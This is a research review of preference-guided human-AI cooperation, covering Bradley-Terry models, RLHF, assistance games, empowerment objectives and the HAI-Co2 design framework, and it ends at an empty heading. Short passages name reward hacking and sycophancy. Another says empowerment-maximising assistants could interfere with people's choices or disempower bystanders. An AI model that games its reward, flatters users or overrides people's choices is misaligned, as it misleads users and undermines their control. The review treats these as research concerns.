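# Human-AI cooperation in problem solving guided by preference feedback: evidence and open questions

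## How preferences can steer joint work on a problem

In human-AI cooperation guided by preference feedback, an AI system produces candidate solutions and a person steers it by showing which ones are better. The person might compare two designs, rate an answer, edit a draft or reject a suggestion, and each of these acts is a preference signal. The system uses these signals to build a utility model, a running estimate of how good each option is, and uses that estimate to choose what to show the person next. The approach suits problems where people can recognise a good solution more easily than they can specify one, as in much of design, writing and research.

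### Fifty choices about a banner

Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, built a program for recolouring online advertisements and gave it to 11 professional designers at a Japanese agency. For one test banner, which advertised a fictional smartphone, the program reduced the picture to six colours, kept the brightest and the darkest, and let the other four change. Each of those four has a red, a green and a blue value, so 12 numbers describe any version of the banner.

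The designer sees two versions and clicks the better one, which took 4.2 seconds on average. The program records only which version won, without a score or a reason. It then updates its utility model, here a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every possible colouring and how uncertain each estimate is. The estimates tend to rise for colourings similar to the winner and fall for those similar to the loser, while colourings unlike any the designer has seen stay uncertain. Two new versions then appear, and the task ends after fifty clicks, or about three and a half minutes of choosing.

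The program picks the next pair by finding the two versions whose better member has the highest expected utility. If the model gives both versions the same estimated utility, the better one will exceed that estimate, on average, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. The rule therefore favours pairs that look promising but whose difference in utility is still uncertain. The program multiplies the expected utility of the better version by the probability that both versions reach a minimum predicted click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on an ad. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting in few trials by using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next trial.

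The same loop can work on things that people wouldn't describe in 12 numbers. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of software that simulates a double pendulum. The AI drafts two specifications. The user picks one, deletes two of its modules and adds another for error handling. The AI then turns these edits into written rules about what the user wants before it drafts the next pair. Edits give the AI more information than a choice between drafts because they show which part was wrong.

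Comparisons seem to be an efficient form of feedback. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people steer either a text summariser or a photo editor using one of six feedback interfaces. People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds before they stopped than people who compared two. However, the two interfaces used different search algorithms, which may explain some of the difference.

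### From choices to utilities

A click is not a number, so the system needs a rule that connects clicks to utilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the first option has utility u₁ and the second has utility u₂, then

P(the person picks the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

With utilities of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the person has a 69% chance of picking the first option. Equal utilities give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so utilities of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, and the scale has no natural zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo, who published it in 1929 as a measure of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The banner program uses a similar model, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, whose curve is derived from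 the normal distribution instead.

The system learns by looking for the utilities that make the person's actual choices most probable under the formula. Suppose it currently estimates the utilities of two options at 1.2 and 0.4, which gives the first option a 0.69 probability of being chosen. If the person picks the first option, the system widens the gap between the estimates by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the person picks the second, it narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.69, more than twice as much, because that choice was less expected.

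All of this assumes that every option can be placed on one stable scale, and that the person's departures from it are independent random errors. The single scale greatly reduces the data needed, because the Bradley-Terry model describes the probabilities for all 45 pairs of ten options with nine numbers. But the model cannot represent a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people do produce such cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons.

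A buyer might, for example, prefer A to B on price, B to C on looks, and C to A on comfort. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a system fitting the formula to such preferences still finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appeared. Suppose each option in the cycle beats the next one 80% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fit gives three equal utilities and predicts 50% for every pair. If A is compared with B far more often than the other pairs are compared, A ranks first and B last, though the person's preferences haven't changed. In a session like the banner task, the program picks the pairs, so its choices can affect the final ranking.

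The scale probably also changes over time. Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective mid-session. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on older psychological research in which people formed preferences on the spot and could choose A over B yet rate B higher. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had 50 people compare AI-written texts and secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four swaps. Some people who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a trace of that preference had survived. The texts were also unfamiliar, and a designer working on her own banner may be harder to fool.

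Sometimes a person has no preference to report. Ou and colleagues (2022) list nine optimisation methods, of which one allows ties and none allows "I don't know" as an answer.

### Taste, evidence and verdicts on a partner

A click shows that someone ranked one option above another, but not what they were judging. What would make the click wrong depends on what they were judging.

When the goal is to satisfy a person's taste, no outside measurement can prove that taste wrong. An error is then a choice the person would take back on a second look, and collecting more comparisons should average such errors out. This works only if the person's taste is already settled. If they are forming the preference as they choose, their answers may not converge, even with more comparisons.

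A preference can also be evidence about something measurable. A chemist who prefers one of two experiments is guessing that it will yield more, and running both experiments can show that the guess is wrong. A chemist can be consistently wrong, and asking again then only repeats the mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula does not correct for misconceptions that people share, because it treats errors as random and a shared misconception pushes answers in the same direction.

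Before building their program, Iwai and colleagues tested this kind of judgement by asking 12 professional designers to rank three sets of three banners that had already run online. The designers ranked each set twice, once by how much they liked the banners and once by expected click-through rate. Three of the 36 click-through forecasts matched the real order, compared with about six expected from random guessing. The rankings by liking ran against the real order in 23 of 36 cases, compared with 18 expected by chance. Because all the designers ranked the same three sets, one unusual set could shift a dozen rankings at once. The results give good reason to doubt designers' forecasts of clicks, but they are much weaker evidence that viewers are less likely to click on banners designers like.

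Because of this result, the program handles the click-through rate itself and the designer judges only looks. In the comparison condition, designers had to consider both, so each choice mixed their taste with their forecast of the click-through rate, and the utility model could not separate the two. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) makes the same distinction in research on interface design, between searches for what designers or audiences like and searches for settings that measurably improve users' performance.

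People also have preferences about the partner itself. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game with two AI teammates and asked which one they preferred. They analysed the answers with a Bradley-Terry model and found that neither the person's score nor the AI's did much to predict the choice. Such a choice is reliable evidence of which partner someone likes, but a developer or buyer would be wrong to take it as proof that the preferred partner produces better work. The risk is greatest with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users when correction would serve them better. This mistake is tempting because public rankings of language models, as Fang and colleagues describe, also apply the Bradley-Terry formula to people's choices between two models' answers.

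### Feedback for one session, feedback for everyone

The banner designer's clicks steer one search for one person, and if a click was a mistake, the next few can correct it. Theorists model this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of signal over a much longer period. People compare two answers to the same prompt, usually many people over many prompts. Developers then use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a utility score. Because the network works from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This adjustment affects everyone who uses the model, including people who made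 no comparisons.

A user who dislikes the results of training can steer the current conversation but cannot simply undo the training. Training also constantly pushes the language model toward higher scores, and the model may produce answers that score well without being better, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

Pooling many people's choices can also hide disagreement among them. If 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the fitted model gives short answers a utility advantage of about 0.4, the same as if every annotator mildly preferred short answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of three or more answers rather than comparisons of two. The problem does not arise in a session with one person unless that person's aims change during the session.

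### Measuring what the pair achieves

Researchers need a measure other than the person's satisfaction to find out whether the cooperation works. The joint outcome is the quality of what the person and AI produce together, measured by, for example, correct diagnoses, real clicks or the yield of an experiment. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports a study in which users compared plans for solving a problem and then carried one out, so researchers could compare the users' preferences with their accuracy and time. Having to compare plans first made no clear difference to how well people did.

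When the goal is to satisfy someone's taste, it is harder to find a measure of success that is separate from their preferences. One solution is to fix the target in advance. Iwai and colleagues did this in a simulation, where they replaced the designer with a rule that always chose the version closer to a reference image, then measured how close the search came to that image. With real designers, they relied on questionnaires and interviews. Between seven and nine of the 11 designers answered favourably on each of four questions, but the products were fictional, so there were no real clicks to count.

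A joint outcome also needs something to compare it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than the better of the two alone. They illustrate the difference with an earlier experiment, in which people classified items with advice from an AI:

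| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. Without an AI-alone comparison, the hotel task would look more successful, with a gain of 14 points against 9 for the bird task, even though the AI did better on hotel reviews without the person. If the person-alone comparison were missing instead, the bird task would appear to show a 17-point gain, measured against the AI, even though people already scored 81% by themselves.

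Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that synergy depends on each side being able to correct the other's errors. The final answers beat the AI's only if the person corrects more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. On the hotel reviews, people spoiled about four more answers than they corrected in every hundred.

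Augmentation can still be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as in cases Vaccaro and colleagues mention. Elsewhere, anyone deciding how to organise the work needs to compare the person and AI together with both the person alone and the AI alone, and few experiments supply both comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone. For the other 1,784, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the person's involvement made the results better or worse than the AI's own.

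## Theory: an assistant that has to learn a hidden goal

The designer in the banner task knew which colours she liked, and the program had to work that out from her clicks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a formal model of such situations, which most researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment. A parameter, θ, describes the person's goal, and only the person sees it. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal. At every step, both players see the state of the environment, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

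The assistant's job is to earn reward for the person without adopting the person's desires as its own. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the assistant should fetch it for them, not learn to want coffee itself. The model also covers much more than comparisons. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from preference signals as the special case in which the person's actions only inform the assistant. In the general game, the person can also do part of the work, and each action then both advances the task and gives the assistant information about the goal.

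### Why the person teaches and the assistant asks

Because both players receive the same reward, the person benefits from everything the assistant later gets right, so she may do better by giving up some reward now to show it what she wants. The assistant receives her actual reward, not its estimate of it, so asking her a question can be worthwhile if the answer might change what it does. The designer doesn't need to add a separate bonus for teaching or asking.

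Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching half with office supplies. Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the assistant starts with no idea which she prefers. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she were working alone, her best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. But an assistant that sees two staples learns only that she prefers staples by some unknown margin, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02, but the assistant infers that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

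Making one of each is her best choice whenever she values a paperclip at between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) and a staple at one minus that value. Someone working alone would have a reason to make one of each only if they valued a paperclip at exactly 0.5, and even then it would be no better than the alternatives.

The same researchers simulated a larger version in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then has to find good squares by itself. A person who ignores the robot's learning steers it to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that square is. A person who takes the robot's learning into account also visits other good squares. Across 500 random goals, the robot lost less reward when the demonstration took its learning into account. The people were simulated, so the experiment shows that teaching this way can help the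 robot, but not whether real people do it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, even though each player's best strategy depends on the other's. In the reduced problem, a coordinator sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the person a rule that covers every possible goal ("if you prefer staples, do this; if you prefer paperclips, do that") and tells the assistant what to do. The person applies the rule to her real goal, and her action gives the coordinator evidence about that goal. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty.

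An optimal assistant can therefore ignore the history of the game and track only the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal. The reduced problem is much easier than a general game between two players with private information, but it can still be very hard. With ten possible goals and ten possible actions, the coordinator has ten billion rules to choose from at each step.

### When a question is worth its cost

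A smaller game shows when asking is worthwhile. The person's goal is A with 60% probability and B with 40%. The right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. The assistant can act at once or first ask her which goal she has, which reduces its payoff by 1.

If the assistant acts on its best guess, A, it earns 6 on average. If it asks someone who answers correctly 90% of the time and follows the answer, it earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average. With an accuracy of q, asking earns 10q − 1, which is more than 6 only if q is above 70%. At 60% accuracy, asking wouldn't raise the assistant's average earnings even if nothing were deducted for it, because an answer of "B" would only bring the odds to 50:50.

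The assistant has to decide whether to ask on the basis of the accuracy it assumes, which may be wrong:

| True accuracy | Assumed accuracy | What the assistant does | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Asks and follows the answer | 8 |
| 60% | 60% | Acts on its best guess | 6 |
| 60% | 90% | Asks and follows the answer | 5 |
| 90% | 60% | Acts on its best guess | 6 |
| 10% | 90% | Asks and follows the answer | 0 |
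| 10% | 10% | Asks and does the opposite | 8 |

An assistant that overrates the person's accuracy can do worse than one that ignores her. In the third row, the assistant expects 8 but earns 5, less than it would have earned alone. Its odds for the two goals were correct, and its only mistake was about how reliably she answers. The assistant in the fourth row underrates her accuracy and misses a gain of 2, but it does no worse than it would alone.

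### Wrong models of the person

Most work on inferring goals assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the utilities multiplied by β. This model also treats mistakes as random.

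In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people whose mistakes follow a pattern, caused by biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism, and had a program infer each person's goal from her behaviour. When the program treated a biased person as noisily rational, its estimates could be worse than the probabilities it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she plans ahead. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

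In many cases, a program that modeled the right type of bias in the person but got its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

In the last row of the table, a person who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, because the assistant knows her pattern. Biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they preferred, so their driving revealed only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road while the others merged, so their driving revealed 0.70 units. The program benefited only because it knew how short-sighted the drivers were.

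Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They first show that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can stay within any margin of error of the model, however small, and the program can still get her goal badly wrong. Such a person is possible for any set of observed actions, but she is contrived, because her behaviour departs from the model at exactly those actions.

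Their second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to the goal. Roughly, if a change in the goal makes an action less attractive, more change in the same direction must not make it attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred goal is then at most (2/c) × D. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one goal from another. In experiments in a gridworld and a moon-landing game, some of which used a bias derived from real people's play, small errors in the model of the person also did not lead to large errors in the inferred goal. This seems a good reason to work on better models of people, although Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness condition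 fails.

An assistant can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible target shape needs both new blocks beside the stack. The other, an L, needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% probability for the first shape and 70% for the L. The person wants the first shape, so she puts her block beside the stack.

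A literal robot treats this as the act of someone working alone. Everyone who wants the first shape would put a block at the side, and so would half of the people who want the L. The probability of the first shape rises only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%. The L is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would also have finished the L, so she had no way to get the shape she wanted. The same happens whenever her shape starts with a probability below one third.

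Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what they reveal. Someone who wanted the L would put her block on top, which leaves no doubt, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the first shape. The researchers prove that this reasoning finds the best strategies after one round of analysis in games where such signals do not disadvantage the person, provided she is close to perfectly rational. They tested it on the block example, without human participants.

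The same example shows that the new robot can score lower than the literal one if people are not teaching. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. A person who teaches always gets the full score of 2 with the new robot. But a person who wants the L and doesn't care about the order will put her block at the side half the time, and the new robot will then spoil the shape. With people like this and the same 30:70 odds, the new robot averages 1.3 and the literal robot 1.4. A developer would have to watch people build to know which robot to use.

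### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

The results so far describe good strategies but not how two separate players would arrive at them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with proven performance guarantees. Each round has its own goal, which only the person sees. She acts, the assistant responds, and both observe the reward. The assistant learns one response to each of her actions, and she chooses the action whose response suits her current goal.

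Over T rounds, the algorithms guarantee about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person spell out a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall per round takes only about four times as many rounds.

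The proof relies on diminishing returns. Each extra button adds less because the person uses only the best one for each goal. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and a pair may do better in a particular game. But no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

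The guarantee relies on demanding assumptions about the person. In each round, she must compute a joint plan for both players from all her past goals and follow her half of it. Her plan must also change rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant needs to know little about the game, but it must see the reward after every round, which the banner program never receives. The goals can differ from round to round but must not depend on earlier rounds, so the guarantee does not cover a person whose goal changes because of the work itself. For more complex games, algorithms such as AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) perform well in experiments but lack such a proof.

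### Several people with different goals

With two or more people, the assistant can no longer share one goal with everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that tries to maximise some combination of people's rewards, such as their sum, while each person cares only about their own. This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

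Suppose nine people share an assistant that orders one dish for all of them. Four ask for pizza, three for curry and two for soup, so the assistant orders pizza. If the two who asked for soup prefer curry to pizza, they do better by asking for curry, which then wins five to four. An assistant that takes requests at face value would then wrongly infer that nobody wants soup.

Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If the assistant's later actions matter much more to people than the demonstrations they give, a deterministic rule can guarantee each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only by letting one person decide or by allowing only two outcomes. The researchers also built a program that searches for misleading demonstrations in a small gridworld with two simulated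 people. Honesty was the second person's best strategy under one set of goals, but under another she did better by taking a route that was worse for her during the demonstration and shifted what the assistant learned.

People have less reason to misreport their preferences when they experience the results of the choices they demonstrate. Suppose each person has to eat the dish she asks for on each of 21 days, and the assistant then orders once for everyone, based on each person's most frequent choice. If her favourite is worth at most 1 to her and at least 0.1 more than any other dish, she must make at least 11 false choices to mislead the assistant. She loses at least 1.1 by doing so, which is more than she could gain from the final order. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The drawback is that the assistant spends a long time watching people before it does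 anything for the group.

Even when people choose honestly, their choices show the assistant what each of them likes best, but not how much they would mind the alternatives. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant that learns only favourites can keep losing reward for the group at a constant rate, however long the game lasts. With a single person, the same method loses no more reward once it has found that person's favourite.

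### Help without working out the goal

An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment, the influence her actions have over what happens next, instead of inferring her goal. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between her actions and future states, or how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing her actions. If she can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes, her empowerment is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that unlocks a door and doubles the number of outcomes to eight raises that maximum to 3 bits without needing to know which room she wants to enter.

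*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) connects this measure to the person's reward. Under its assumptions,

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √empowerment

The result assumes that the person is noisily rational and can reach every state, that all possible goals are equally likely, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It is an average over all those goals, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a person with one particular goal.

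In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports these scores for three assistants paired with a simulated cook:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment scored highest in every kitchen, but the assistant that inferred the reward did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The result is weak evidence against goal inference in general, since a better inference method might have closed the gap.

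Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming. They trained an assistant to complete code only as far as a language model could readily predict it, then leave the next decision to the programmer. Eighteen people each tried this assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length, and fourteen said they would enjoy the new one more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. People preferred it even though they accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 each against 21.

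These figures measure preference and use, not the joint outcome. The evidence on outcomes comes from language models that stood in for programmers on 554 competition problems. On average, these simulated programmers solved nearly three times as many problems with an assistant trained with the stopping rule as with one trained without it. Short suggestions alone probably don't explain the gain. Cutting an untrained assistant's suggestions to ten tokens (word fragments) brought acceptance close to the trained assistant's level in two of the three models tested, but the simulated programmers solved fewer problems.

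Empowerment can also reward the wrong kind of influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment may choose an interface that controls many irrelevant things over one that lets her reach every goal she might have. For example, a panel that produces 1,000 different light patterns offers about 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with two buttons, one for each of the two meals she might want, offers only 1 bit, even though it is the only one that can feed her. An existing measure of power, by Heitzig and Potham, instead uses the probability that she would reach each of her possible goals if she pursued it. The paper proves that a high score on this measure guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but high empowerment does not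 guarantee that she can reach any of her goals. It does not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

Measuring people's power by the goals they could achieve brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also works with possible goals, and combines the power of many people into one objective. An assistant built this way needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, even though it does not have to know what anyone currently wants. If that model is wrong, the assistant's estimate of what people can achieve may be wrong too.

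Sometimes a person's goal requires giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family whose choice of holidays narrows after they decide to have a child. An assistant that only maximised options would have an incentive to interfere with that decision. More options for one person can also mean fewer for another, as when a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the only free meeting rooms. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

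### From theorems to people

A theorem about assistance games applies to anyone who fits its assumptions, but some theorems assume much more about people than others, and counterexamples assume little. The paperclip game shows that a sensible person may depart from her best solo behaviour, so developers shouldn't assume that every demonstration shows exactly what she would do alone. Gibbard's theorem shows that people will sometimes have a reason to misreport, but not how often they act on it.

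Guarantees of good performance require more, because the reduction to a single decision-maker assumes that someone can program both players with a joint plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the result could still help train people to be better teachers. Experimenters can also use the theorems to decide what to measure. In the asking game, the decision depends on whether the person's answers are right more than 70% of the time, which a trial with real users could estimate.

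Checking an inferred goal is harder because experimenters have no independent record of what a real person wants, which is partly why Chan and colleagues used simulated people. They would have to infer it from her behaviour or statements, using assumptions that may be wrong. And if she forms her preferences while choosing, there may be no fixed θ to find. Fixing the goal in advance avoids both problems, but people who have just received a goal probably know it more exactly than most people know their own.

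## Design proposals: working out the goal while solving the problem

People who have never commissioned software can rarely list in advance everything it should do. They find out partly by looking at drafts. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person knows her goal from the start and only the assistant has to learn it. Dutta and colleagues, whose double-pendulum software appeared in the opening section, propose that the person and the AI work out the goal together while they build the solution.

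### Goals that people form as they choose

Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete set of preferences before they are asked. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If both answers had reflected one stable utility, people should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result.

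Multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research that helps people choose between options with competing merits, starts from a similar view. Dutta and colleagues quote a description of the field in which a decision-maker's preferences "do not pre-exist in the DM's mind". The analyst helps build them, so the analyst's questions can lead the decision-maker to form new preferences as well as reveal existing ones.

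Suppose someone starts looking for a bicycle with only the price in mind. While comparing two models, she remembers that she'll have to carry the bicycle up three flights of stairs, and she then prefers light ones. A defender of assistance games could say that she wanted an easy commute all along and has only learned which bicycles provide one. That seems fair in her case, because she would probably have remembered the stairs whichever models she saw first.

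The reply fails if her final preference depends on how she reached it. If she would have come to care about speed after seeing racing bicycles first, but about carrying capacity after seeing cargo bicycles first, there is no single hidden goal for an assistant to find. Experimenters could test for this by showing people the same options in different orders and comparing their final preferences. Dutta and colleagues argue that experts' preferences usually evolve as they explore a problem, but did not run such an experiment.

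### From a specification to a working program

The HAI-Co2 framework (short for human-AI co-construction) treats problem solving as a search through a space of candidate solutions, some unfinished. The space has several levels of abstraction. In the software example, the top level contains plain-language specifications, the middle contains UML diagrams (which show a program's parts and how they connect), and the bottom contains Python programs. Each program corresponds to one diagram and each diagram to one specification, but a specification can lead to many diagrams, and a diagram to many programs.

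Every candidate x has a utility U_t(x), which depends on time t because the person and the AI may revise what they want as they work. The utility can combine several measures, such as a program's speed and memory use. It also covers hard constraints, such as whether the program runs. Neither partner knows U_t directly, so the AI has to improve its utility model while it searches for a candidate that scores well.

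The AI can help work out the goal by supplying information. In one example from the paper, an AI helping a person plan a trip has read many online reviews and warns her about a pattern of refused hotel bookings. The warning may change her idea of a good plan.

A person who judges a diagram is judging something that can't run yet, so the framework needs a way to connect its utility to the programs that might follow from it:

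U_t(x′) = α({U_t(x) : f(x) = x′})

Here x′ is the diagram, f takes each program to its diagram, and α is a function that combines the utilities of all the programs that would implement x′. The same step connects specifications to diagrams. The paper leaves α open, but the choice can change which diagram looks better. Suppose one diagram could lead to three programs with utilities of 9, 3 and 3, and another to three with a utility of 6 each. The first diagram wins by 9 to 6 if α takes the maximum, but the second wins by 6 to 5 if α takes the average. The maximum suits an AI that can reliably find the best program, while the average suits one that is equally likely to write any of the three.

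For the demonstration, Dutta and colleagues gave separate instances of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, different instructions for each step. The user asks for the pendulum software in Python and chooses between a specification with seven modules and one with five. After the user has picked the longer one and edited its list of modules, a component called the preference decoder writes five rules:

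- build the software in Python
- use a detailed modular design
- leave out the utilities module
- leave out the configuration module
- include error handling and logging

Four of these rules restate something the user said or did. The rule about a detailed design is a guess based on the user's choice between the two specifications. Only the longer one had a module for analysis and reporting, and the user may have chosen it for that reason. A mistaken rule could do lasting damage because the system also uses the rules to reject drafts that the user never sees.

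The paper also sketches a numerical way to learn from edits, which the demonstration does not use. If a person changes x into x′, the difference U_t(x′) − U_t(x) measures how much the edit was worth to her. If utility is roughly linear for small changes, the AI can learn what each kind of change is worth and apply this to other drafts. This approximation fails when a program's parts depend on one another. For example, error handling is worth more in a program that reads users' files than in one that doesn't.

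With the rules in place, the AI writes another pair of specifications, and the user chooses one with six modules that includes all the edits. The AI turns this specification into four diagrams, with its randomness set high so that they differ. In a knockout tournament, GPT-4 Turbo compares two diagrams at a time against the specification and the rules until two remain, then writes a Python program from each. The user runs both programs, picks one, and can report errors or ask for something new. That feedback and a summary of the tournament start the next round of revisions, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

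The tournament saves the user work, but it can eliminate the diagram she would have liked best. Suppose the AI picks that diagram in 80% of its comparisons. With four diagrams, her favourite needs one win to become a finalist, so it has an 80% chance. With 16, it needs three wins, and the chance falls to about 51%. This is a particular problem for someone who is still forming her goal, because she can't revise it in response to a design she never sees.

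The paper is a position paper, and it describes the demonstration as an illustration that "does not claim scientific rigor on its own". Dutta and colleagues did not build a dedicated utility function for the task or extract preferences from people actually using the system. They did, however, run a small comparison. Fourteen doctoral students in natural language processing each read two transcripts, one of a user working with HAI-Co2 and one of a user working with GPT-4 Turbo alone, and said which assistant was better:

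| Question | Students who preferred HAI-Co2 |
|---|---|
| Incorporating the user's initial preferences | 12 of 14 |
| Adapting when preferences changed | 11 of 14 |
| Making only relevant changes | 11 of 14 |
| Making all the necessary changes | 11 of 14 |
| Suitability for software development overall | 12 of 14 |

The students read about sessions they had not steered, and nobody measured the joint outcome. Both assistants ran on the same model, so the framework probably accounts for much of the difference in the transcripts. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the levels, the written rules and the tournament.

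Measuring the joint outcome would also be harder than usual, because a goal that changes during the work gives evaluators more than one target. Dutta and colleagues propose testing the solution with the field's own measures of correctness, regardless of how the goal changed. Evaluators would separately check whether the drafts followed the person's feedback, whether the levels stayed consistent with one another, and how much computing and mental effort the process required.

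### Whether the AI still needs a partner

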